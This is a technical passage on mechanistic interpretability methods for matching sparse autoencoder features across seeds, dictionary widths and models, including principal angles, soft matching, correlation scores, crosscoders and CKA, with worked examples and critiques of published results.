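Wide dictionaries can also combine features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square". It needs only one active feature at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours it. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally, "blue square"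 has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so neither is the better match.

Some splitting may be unavoidable. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, study concepts that need more than one dimension, such as the months, which lie on a ring in the language model Mistral-7B. Suppose a concept fills part of a $q$-dimensional subspace with vectors of length $t$, and the SAE can use at most $k < q$ directions at once. To keep every error below $\varepsilon$, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to

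$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k}.$$

When each point on a ring is represented by one active direction, halving the error takes twice as many directions, and keeping it to 10% or less takes 32. If the data fill the ring evenly, the first direction could go anywhere, so two runs may choose different sets. This hardly matters with 32 directions per run, because each has a neighbour within 6 degrees in the other run, but with three per run the nearest neighbour can be 60 degrees away.

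### Principal angles

In the earlier pair of runs with axes 45 degrees apart, no pairing can score above 0.71, although the two planes are identical.

Principal angles compare the planes themselves. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and let $V$ do the same for the other. The singular values of $U^{\top}V$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. In the example,

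$$U^{\top}V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a rotation matrix, so both singular values are 1 and both angles are zero.

A useful summary for two subspaces of dimension $r$ is the average squared cosine, $\|U^{\top}V\|_F^2 / r$, where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U^{\top}V$. Two unrelated subspaces in $d$ dimensions score $r/d$ on average. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that is 0.003 for two planes, 0.13 for subspaces of 100 dimensions and 0.65 for subspaces of 500. Two 500-dimensional subspaces must share at least 232 dimensions, because their combined 1,000 dimensions exceed the available 768 by that amount.

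The researcher also has to choose which features form a group. If that choice uses both runs, for example by picking the group in run B that best fits a group in run A, the researcher has to repeat the same search when computing the null.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

The largest study of whether seeds merely choose different axes is by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active on each token. For every feature they estimated a reappearance probability, the share of the other 95 runs that contain a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

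$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(a_i,\ b^{(k)}_j\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is nearest-neighbour matching, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features.

The average probability was about 0.75, with clusters near 0 and 1. The 52% of features already mentioned, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, count as stable. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% must average roughly 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.75. The unstable share varied widely with the network, layer and width, from 0.5% in one Gemma 2 2B setting to 47% in one for Pythia-160M.

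As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though many features still had accurate descriptions. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the shared order of the training data is probably not enough on its own to make features stable.

Unstable features also matter less to the network. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers set the codes of four unstable features to zero for every stable one. By those averages, this removed about 1.6 times as many activations, yet it damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable features did.

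Many unstable features concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable ones more often concern phrases or grammatical roles, such as reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

The case for reproducible subspaces starts from effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions really uses. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions and $q_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

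$$\exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\right).$$

In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 times the 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 0.80 times for stable ones. It would also be about 0.80 times for 768 random directions. If the samples were near that size, stable features were spread about as widely as random directions, while unstable ones were more concentrated.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the leading singular directions of one run's unstable features captured almost as much of a second run's unstable features as the second run's own leading directions did. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable features from one run's decoder directions also worked nearly as well on another run.

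This is weaker evidence for shared subspaces than it looks. An effective rank of 0.65 corresponds to about 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size captures, on average, 65% of the squared length of any set of directions. The paper reports a random baseline for subspace overlap on artificial data but not on GPT-2. Random directions with the activations' real covariance would be a stricter control. The classifier is better evidence because it separates unstable features from the others, but it could do so even if the unstable features shared only a single direction. Together, the results support the claim that unstable features concentrate in the same broad region in every run, but they don't show that two runs differ only by a rotation within that region.

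The artificial data had 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of them lay in a single plane. Each vector was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the other 80 planted features almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces those features spanned were more alike than random ones.

Rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation here either. If a run had 20 directions at random angles in a plane, at least one would lie within 46 degrees of any given direction more than 99% of the time, and it would count as a match at the 0.7 threshold. Some learned directions probably point partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present the model as one possible mechanism and do not claim it accounts for every unstable feature.

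Reappearance probabilities can be used to build a more stable SAE, whatever the mechanism. The same researchers pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction a little.

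### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

When one dictionary is twice as wide as another, one-to-one matching leaves at least half of the wider dictionary's features unmatched. To test whether such features add information, Leask and colleagues add them to the narrower SAE, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature adds information. If it rises, the narrower SAE probably represented that information already, and the stitched version includes it twice.

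Bussmann and Leask give the counts for adding each feature of a 1,536-feature SAE, one at a time, to a 768-feature SAE:

| Cosine with nearest feature in the narrower SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Of the features with a cosine below 0.7, 96% reduced the error, but so did 32% of those above 0.7. A low cosine was therefore a reliable sign of new information, while a high cosine was a much less reliable sign of redundancy. The same threshold also doesn't suit every network. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

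One method links every pair of features whose similarity is above a threshold, then replaces each connected group of features from one decomposition with the linked features from the other. Three narrow features can therefore replace one broad one. This gives a simple many-to-many correspondence, but a chain of links can group features that have little to do with each other, and a lower threshold makes such chains more likely.

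Leask and colleagues looked for combined features like "blue square" by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

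The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of a typical direction is not a combination of these parts. Its features resembled those of ordinary SAEs of similar width. The authors conclude that no single width is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features.

### Persistence across widths

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a network's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and the data and the SAE's sparsity meet certain conditions, then wider SAEs recover a growing list of the most common ones. Many features of a narrow SAE should therefore persist, that is, have a match in every wider SAE.

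They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with nine widths from 512 to 131,072. A match required a cosine of at least 0.7 under one-to-one matching. For Google's Gemini embedding model, they also retrained three of the SAEs with a new seed:

| Width | Matched in a new seed at the same width | Matched in every wider SAE | Number of wider SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
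| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 8 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 5 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 2 |

The first column of percentages shows how many of the failures to persist in the second could be due to the seed rather than the width. At a width of 32,768, changing only the seed leaves 45% of features unmatched, so most of the failures may be unrelated to width. At 512, the seed accounts for very few of them. The persistence figures also can't be compared directly with each other, because a feature of the narrowest SAE has to be matched in eight comparisons and a feature of the widest SAE in the table in only two.

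Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that 26% to 59% of directions matched. The median for principal components was 1%. This is a useful contrast, but it does not show what two SAEs without common features would score, because principal components must be perpendicular and depend on the overall variance of the data.

The theory predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is wide enough. The clearest example is a feature for words that start with "a". The table gives the share of words with each two-letter start on which it was active:

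| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the "a" feature. This is called absorption, and it can cause false replication. The "a" feature in the 2,048-feature SAE still pointed almost entirely along the widest SAE's "a" direction, so comparing decoder cosines would show a match, even though the feature was inactive on most of the "ab" words.

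When Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower SAEs more active features, the dip disappeared, which suggests that overly strict sparsity causes some splitting. That could reconcile their results with those of Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs had only about 35 to 44 active features at every width. But the change also lowered persistence in most of their tests, from 72.6% to 58.7% for the 4,096-feature Gemini SAE. Their argument that narrow SAEs mix atomic features is also partly circular, because they use the widest SAE's features as stand-ins for the atomic features. They have not yet tested the theory on a language model's residual stream.

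### Soft matching and energy weights

Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams (2023) introduced in *Soft Matching Distance*, lets a feature divide its weight among several partners. If the dictionaries have $n_A$ and $n_B$ features and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of a pair, the score is

$$\max_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,s_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_A}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_B}.$$

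The entry $P_{ij}$ is the weight moved from feature $i$ to feature $j$. Finding $P$ is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest cost.

Soft matching only partly solves the splitting problem. When both decompositions have the same number of features, an ordinary one-to-one matching already achieves the best score. Soft matching also never adds a feature's partners together, so in the French example the score is still 0.58 even though a third of the broad feature's weight goes to each narrow one.

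Changing the weights can help more. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) weights each feature by its energy, which is its average squared code as a share of the total. In the earlier example, one run learned X, X, X, Y and the other learned X, Y, Y, Y, and one-to-one matching scored 0.5. If X and Y have equal energy and the copies take turns being active, the three copies of X in the first run together have as much energy as the single X in the second. Both runs then put half their weight on X and half on Y, so the score based on decoder cosines is 1.

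The resulting plan also shows when one feature matches only part of another. In SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, the plan assigned 99% of the weight of one feature for "mom", "dad" and "my" to a similar feature in another run. That weight made up only 55% of the second feature's total, so the second feature also covered other things.

Energy weights suit claims about how much of the network's activity two runs describe in the same way. They are a poor choice for someone looking for a rare feature, since a dictionary could miss it and the score would barely change. They don't hide rare features completely, though. On GPT-2 and two other models, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the lowest-energy features, which together held only 10% of the total energy, caused 28% to 40% of the measured disagreement. The highest-energy features, which held 50% of the total, caused 16%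 to 29%.

Their method adds a penalty that spreads the weight over more partners, which makes the plan unique and easy to compute, but even an SAE compared with itself then no longer scores perfectly. Correcting for these self-comparisons reduced the measured difference in disagreement between two topics by about 75% at the strongest penalty they tried, but changed it little at half that strength or less. Self-comparison gives the score for perfect agreement, but a null control is still needed to find the score expected without real agreement.

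### Regressing one feature on several

Regression does add partners together. To test whether features $b_1, \dots, b_m$ in one run jointly reproduce feature $a$ in another, one can choose the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\Big\|a - \sum_{j} \beta_j b_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j \beta_j^2.$$

This is ridge regression. Replacing $\beta_j^2$ with $|\beta_j|$ gives sparse regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, leaving a short list of partners. The vectors can be decoder directions, or lists of codes over many inputs.

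In the French example, the three narrow directions reproduce the broad one exactly. The rotated axes also reproduce $(1, 0)$ exactly, since it is about 0.71 times the first minus 0.71 times the second. Requiring non-negative coefficients, which suits ReLU features, would rule out the rotation but still allow the French split.

The price of this freedom is a higher chance level. These estimates are for one direction in 768 dimensions and a dictionary of 16,384 random ones:

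| Features allowed in the fit | Share of squared length explained by chance |
|---|---|
| Best 1 | 0.02 |
| Best 3 | About 0.07 |
| Best 10 | About 0.2 |
| All, without a penalty | 1 |

A perfect fit is strong evidence of a split when it uses only three features, but not when it uses the whole dictionary, because even 16,384 random directions can reproduce any vector in the space.

For codes, the coefficients should be fitted on some inputs and scored on others to remove overfitting. Thousands of codes from an SAE with random weights may still predict a trained feature quite well, so the same regression should also be run on an untrained SAE or one trained on surrogate data, with the same penalty and number of candidates. Longon and colleagues did both with soft matching, scoring it on inputs the SAEs had not seen and using randomly initialised SAEs as a control.

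Even when the fit to the codes is good, removing the whole group may not change the network's output in the same way as removing the original feature. Checking this requires an output test like the one Li applied to single pairs.

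## Comparing features across different models

Cosines between decoder directions are no use for comparing features across separately trained networks, because the networks do not share a coordinate system. Suppose a feature in one network points along $(1, 0)$. If we rotate all of that network's activation vectors by 90 degrees and adjust the weights to compensate, the outputs stay the same but the feature now points along $(0, 1)$. The cosine between the old and new directions is 0, although the feature does the same thing as before. The cosine is undefined if the two activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions, as in Pythia-70M, which has 512, and Pythia-160M, which has 768.

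Codes don't have this problem, because they stay the same if the encoder rotates too. Researchers therefore run both networks on the same text and correlate the codes. Let $f_i(t)$ be the code of feature $i$ in model A on token $t$, and $g_j(t)$ the code of feature $j$ in model B. Their Pearson correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (f_i(t) - \bar f_i)(g_j(t) - \bar g_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_i(t) - \bar f_i)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (g_j(t) - \bar g_j)^2}},$$

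where the bars denote averages over all tokens. These correlations replace the cosines in the matrix, and all the earlier pairing rules still apply.

Multiplying one feature's codes by ten doesn't change its correlation with another feature, but redistributing strength among its active tokens does. Suppose two features are active on the same two tokens out of thousands, one with strengths 5 and 1 and the other with strengths 1 and 5. Their correlation is only about $10/26$, or 0.38, but it would be 1 if we replaced every positive code with 1. The researcher has to decide whether the claim is only about when the features are active or also about how strongly they are active.

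### Aligning the tokens

The formula needs one list of positions for both models. This is easy if they share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares only models that share a tokeniser, and *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses two such models in its main experiment.

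Models with different tokenisers need a rule for matching positions in the text. One tokeniser might split "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and another into "unbeliev" and "able". One option is to compare features only where both tokenisers end a token at the same character, here the end of the word. Both models have then received exactly the same text, but the comparison misses any feature that is active only in the middle of words. Another option is to take each feature's largest activation across the tokens in a word, which keeps those features but loses their exact position. Doing this over longer units, such as paragraphs, is riskier because two features that respond to different words on the same topic will start to correlate.

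Even when two models share a tokeniser, matching features may activate at different positions. Wang and colleagues studied Mamba, a language model that carries a running internal state through the text instead of attending directly to earlier tokens as a Transformer does. They found that Mamba often writes information about a token into this state one position late. If its features have the same delay, one could correlate perfectly with a Transformer feature at a lag of one token but hardly at all at a lag of zero. Computing the correlation at both lags would reveal this.

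### Choosing the text

If all the French in a corpus comes from recipes, a French feature in one model can correlate almost perfectly with a recipe feature in the other. More text from the same source won't help distinguish them. The corpus also needs French text on other subjects and recipes in other languages.

The average correlation also depends on the corpus. Wang and colleagues found an average best correlation of 0.68 between a Transformer and Mamba on SlimPajama, a broad text collection, and about 0.74 on both GitHub code and OpenWebText. This difference is larger than the effect of architecture in their main experiment.

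### A Transformer and Mamba

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer of Pythia-160M, a Transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, which has 24. They ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer.

A low correlation could reflect the architecture, the randomness of training a language model, or the randomness of training an SAE. To separate these, they repeated the search with a second Pythia trained from another seed and with a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia:

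| Compared with the original Pythia SAEs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia with another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random SAE of matching width and sparsity | Below about 0.2 |

To measure the architecture's effect, they took each Pythia feature's best correlation in Mamba and subtracted its best correlation in the second Pythia. The difference was within 0.05 of zero for over 60% of features, and between $-0.23$ and 0.07 for 90%.

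The experiment is good evidence that the two models have many similar features, and the pattern held for models with 2.8 billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence of how much the architecture contributes. The average gap between the second Pythia and Mamba is only 0.044. When Wang and colleagues searched in the other direction, from Mamba to Pythia, the average rose to 0.74, higher than between the two Pythias. They attribute this to Mamba having more layers of simple features, which are easier to match. Each Pythia feature also has about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia, which probably makes Mamba look slightly more similar than it is.

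Simple features, such as those for a single token, tended to have the highest correlations. Features for broader themes often scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two models may have features for the same theme that activate most strongly on different examples. One pair, with a correlation of 0.68, consisted of a Pythia feature for "in" indicating location and a Mamba feature for "in" indicating time or location. A threshold of 0.7 would reject this pair, which seems to be a mistake.

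Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture, because a low correlation might mean either that the other model lacks the feature or that it weights the examples differently. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

A feature can also lack a counterpart because of the SAE rather than the model. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained two kinds of SAE on the same layer of Qwen3-8B. One had a standard encoder, whose response grows with the length of the activation vector, and the other responded mostly to the vector's angle. The standard SAE's features with no counterpart in the other SAE were active 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. In a comparison between two models, such features could easily be mistaken for something that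 only one model had learned.

### Selecting pairs before scoring them

Lan and colleagues wanted to know whether matched features are also arranged in the same way in both models. If "king" lies close to "queen" in one dictionary, for example, their counterparts should be close in the other. They paired each feature with its most correlated counterpart. They then dropped features that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose strongest examples had no token in common, and, for the main results, pairs that shared a feature with another pair. About 20% of pairs typically remained.

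Two measures that are unaffected by rotation can compare the decoder directions of paired features from two models. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards directions of low variance, finds the linear combinations in each space that correlate best across the pairs, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all features within each model and computes the rank correlation of the two lists.

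The best-known result compares layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features, and RSA was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004. The two measures suggest quite different degrees of similarity in how the features are arranged, but both scores are far above those for random pairings.

The choice of which feature pairs to keep strongly affects such scores. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, SVCCA rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues removed pairs that shared a partner. For two SAEs on a tiny model trained on children's stories, it rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when they dropped features tied to full stops and padding. Dropping features tied to randomly chosen tokens made no difference, so the filter seems to remove a specific kind of bad match. Filtering this way is reasonable, but the resulting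 score describes only the features that pass the filter. A score of 0.70 on a fifth of the pairs can occur even when the rest agree little or not at all.

The random pairings don't correct for this, because Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs after selecting them. Scoring higher than the shuffled pairs shows that the pairing carries information within the selected set. A null control, such as a network with random weights, has to go through the same matching and filtering.

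A cross-model score also needs a same-model score as a ceiling. Two SAEs trained with different seeds on Pythia-70M had an average SVCCA of 0.376 on matching layers, compared with 0.70 between the two Gemma models. Those Pythia SAEs were trained on just 100 million tokens, so the gap doesn't show that features match better between the Gemma models than between two training runs on the same model. The ceiling has to come from SAEs trained in the same way on one of the models being compared.

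Comparing fewer features raises the score expected by chance. When Lan and colleagues compared groups of related features in the Pythia models, shuffled pairings scored an average of 0.05 for 228 features about time and 0.15 for 24 features about emotions. The emotion features still scored 0.83 when correctly paired.

### Four properties of a sound score

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) present the most systematic study of correlation-based scores in *Who Guards the Guardians?* They examine measures that compare learned codes with known underlying factors. The most common is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which works like PW-MCC but uses correlations between codes and factors instead of cosines between directions. They constructed the codes by formula instead of training an encoder, so any wrong score must come from the measure.

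They propose four properties that a sound score should have, and MCC fails all four:

| Property | What it requires | What MCC does |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance to latent correlation | The score does not depend on how correlated the factors are | Approaches 1 for mixed features as the factors become more correlated |
| Faithfulness to effective dimensionality | The score is 1 only if the codes recover every factor that varies independently | Stays at 1 when nine of ten factors are missing |
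| Invariance to overcompleteness | Extra codes do not change the score if they recover the same factors equally well | Falls as each factor is spread over more codes |
| Insensitivity to uninformative encoders | Noise scores about 0 | Rises when there are few samples |

Correlated factors inflate MCC in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose two factors have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, and a learned feature is simply their sum. Its correlation with either factor is

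$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

A feature that is an equal mixture of two factors has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor when the factors are independent, and 0.97 when the correlation between them is $\rho = 0.9$. In the second case, the feature looks like a nearly perfect copy of one factor even though it is still an equal mixture. A corpus in which all the French text is recipes causes the same problem, because the French and recipe factors are correlated.

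MCC does not penalize dropped factors because it averages only over matched pairs. If there are ten independent factors and a single code that copies one of them, there is only one pair, so MCC is 1 even though nine factors are missing. Lan and colleagues' filter has a similar problem because it removes unmatched features from the score.

Dropping a factor does not always lose information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance. Codes for current and resistance together determine the voltage, so a sound score should not penalise them for omitting it. Regression-based measures, which try to predict every factor from all the codes, handled the simpler case in which one factor is a function of one other, but none of the measures they tested handled a factor that depends jointly on two others.

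MCC wrongly gives low scores to distributed codes, where several codes together represent one factor. Joshi and colleagues tested this with codes that determine a factor only in combination, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. For more than two codes, they divided the factor's range into intervals and gave each interval its own code, much like a split feature in an SAE. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable.

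Regression with a held-out test set did best overall. Correlated factors did not affect it, and it gave noise a score near 0, but it failed on some overcomplete codes. It also does not distinguish a feature from a rotated mixture, so it supports claims about shared information better than claims about shared features.

### Noise and the number of samples

With $m$ candidate codes and $n$ samples, the chance level of MCC is roughly

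$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

This is the earlier formula for random directions, with the number of samples in place of the number of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues compared it with the scores of pure noise:

| Codes divided by samples, $m/n$ | Formula | Observed MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | About 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | About 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | About 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | About 0.95 |

A score of 0.83 for noise is hard to reconcile with the theory. The formula column corresponds to 10 codes, so the third row has 20 samples. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the heavier tails of correlations in small samples, but for normally distributed factors, the exact distribution puts the best of ten chance correlations at only about 0.42. Something else in the experiment probably raised the observed scores.

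They also recommend treating MCC as unreliable when $m/n$ exceeds 0.1. This rule does not apply to wide dictionaries, because the formula depends on $\ln m$ and $n$ separately. Lan and colleagues correlated 32,768 features over 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models, a ratio of 1.1. The formula gives a chance level of 0.03 for this comparison, although a reader might infer 0.95 from the table.

For SAE codes, however, 0.03 is far too low. The formula assumes that every sample carries information about every code, but most SAE codes are zero on almost every token. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the formula would give a chance level of 0.005, but the average for their random SAE could reach almost 0.2. Part of this gap may arise because even random features respond to the text, but sparsity probably contributes too. Joshi and colleagues tested at most 200 codes, none of them from a trained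 SAE.

### Rare features

If a feature is active on ten tokens out of a million, the other 999,990 tokens provide little information about which partner is right, so the correlation depends on about ten samples. With $n = 10$ and 24,576 candidates, the formula gives 1.4. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the formula no longer applies.

When codes are sparse and equally strong, the correlation is easy to work out directly. If two features are active on $a$ and $b$ tokens and share $c$ of them, it is approximately

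$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{ab}}.$$

If two features are each active on ten tokens and share seven of them, their correlation is 0.7. If activity were independent from token to token, unrelated features this rare would seldom share more than one active token, so sharing seven would be strong evidence of a match.

Real text weakens the evidence in two ways. All ten tokens may come from one document, such as an article that repeats an unusual surname. Any feature in the other model that responds to something peculiar to that article will then correlate with this one, so the effective number of samples is closer to one than to ten. Uneven activation strengths can also reduce the effective number of samples. If one token has a code of 10 and the other nine have codes of 1, a feature that is active only on the strongest token still has a correlation of 0.96 with the original.

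More text helps, but rare features need a lot of it. Features in Song and colleagues' rarest group were active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens. At that rate, 30,000 tokens would usually contain no activations, and seeing a feature 100 times would take about 42 million tokens.

Several precautions follow:

- Require a minimum number of active documents as well as active tokens, and report features below it as untested, not as unmatched.
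- Choose the partners on one half of the documents and compute the correlations on the other half, so that a lucky match in the first half gets no credit.
- Estimate the chance level by shifting one model's codes along the corpus by a long distance and repeating the matching. This keeps each feature's sparsity, strengths and clustering but breaks the link between the models.
- Report results separately for rare and common features.

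### Crosscoders

Researchers can train one dictionary on both models instead of matching two finished dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues introduced such a method, the crosscoder, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Each feature has a single code but a separate decoder vector for each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. If one vector has a length near zero, the feature appears to be exclusive to the other model. The two models' tokens still have to line up.

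The original sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. It charges each active feature in proportion to its code times the combined length of its decoder directions:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right).$$

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $s_A$ to model A's activations and one of length $s_B$ to model B's. If the crosscoder reconstructs these with lengths $u$ and $v$, the loss for one occurrence is

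$$(s_A - u)^2 + (s_B - v)^2 + \lambda(u + v).$$

The best choice is $u = s_A - \lambda/2$ and $v = s_B - \lambda/2$, or zero where these are negative. With $s_A = 3$, $s_B = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 2$, the crosscoder learns lengths of 2 and 0. The feature then appears exclusive to model A, although model B has a weaker representation of the same concept.

The penalty also doesn't favor a shared feature over two copies that are each exclusive to one model. A shared feature with decoder length 2 in both models receives the same penalty as one feature with length 2 in model A and another with length 2 in model B. The crosscoder may therefore learn both copies, and a researcher who looks only at decoder lengths would count two differences between the models where there are none.

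Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe both problems in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which compares Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version. They detect these problems by testing how much each apparently exclusive feature helps to reconstruct the other model's activations. They also replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features but doesn't penalize their size. Model B's contribution of 0.9 no longer shrinks to zero, and two exclusive copies count as two active features, where a shared feature would count as one. This change greatly reduced the number of features that falsely appeared exclusive to one model.

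In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve some features for what the models share and give them a weaker penalty. This encourages sharing, but the researcher has to choose how many features to reserve and how much to reduce their penalty.

Neither change addresses Wang and colleagues' concern that crosscoders may show a difference when two models respond to the same concept but most strongly to different examples of it. A single code can't fit both patterns of strength, so two features may reconstruct the activations better than one.

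Crosscoders can also produce false replication. The encoder takes both models' activations as input, so a shared code may come almost entirely from model A. If model B has a different feature that tends to be active on the same tokens, the crosscoder can use that feature's direction for $d_i^B$, and the two features will look like one shared feature. A simple check is to train a separate encoder for each model to predict the shared code from that model's activations alone, then compare the predictions on new text where one concept appears without the other.

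## Using CKA and why unrelated networks can score high

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activation vectors of two whole layers, one from each network, and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. It needs no SAE, feature matching or shared coordinate system, which helps explain its popularity. But a small sample, a search over layers or one extreme input can push the score close to 1 for networks that have little in common. Even a well-measured score of 1 gives no information about individual features.

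### How linear CKA works

Suppose two networks read four texts and have these activation vectors:

| Text | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| French news | $(1,\ 1)$ | $(2,\ 1)$ |
| French recipe | $(1,\ -1)$ | $(2,\ -1)$ |
| English news | $(-1,\ 1)$ | $(-2,\ 1)$ |
| English recipe | $(-1,\ -1)$ | $(-2,\ -1)$ |

In both networks the first coordinate tracks the language and the second tracks the topic, but network B puts the two languages further apart.

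We first centre each network's vectors by subtracting their average, which is already zero here. Then, within each network, we take the inner product of every text with every text, including itself:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 & -3 & -5 \\ 3 & 5 & -5 & -3 \\ -3 & -5 & 5 & 3 \\ -5 & -3 & 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

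Each matrix records which texts the network treats as similar. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, each read as a list of 16 numbers. The products of matching entries add up to 80, and the squared entries add up to 32 in one matrix and 272 in the other, so CKA is $80/\sqrt{32 \times 272}$, or 0.86.

For $n$ inputs, let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the centred activation vectors of the two networks. Then $K = XX^{\top}$, $L = YY^{\top}$ and

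$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

The second form is faster to compute when there are more inputs than dimensions. Other versions replace the inner product with another similarity measure (a kernel), but most studies use the linear version.

Rotating or reflecting all of a network's vectors doesn't change CKA, because their inner products stay the same. Multiplying every vector by the same number doesn't change it either, because cosine similarity ignores overall scale. Stretching a single axis does change CKA, which is why the example scores 0.86 instead of 1. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, advise choosing a measure that ignores exactly the changes the researcher considers unimportant.

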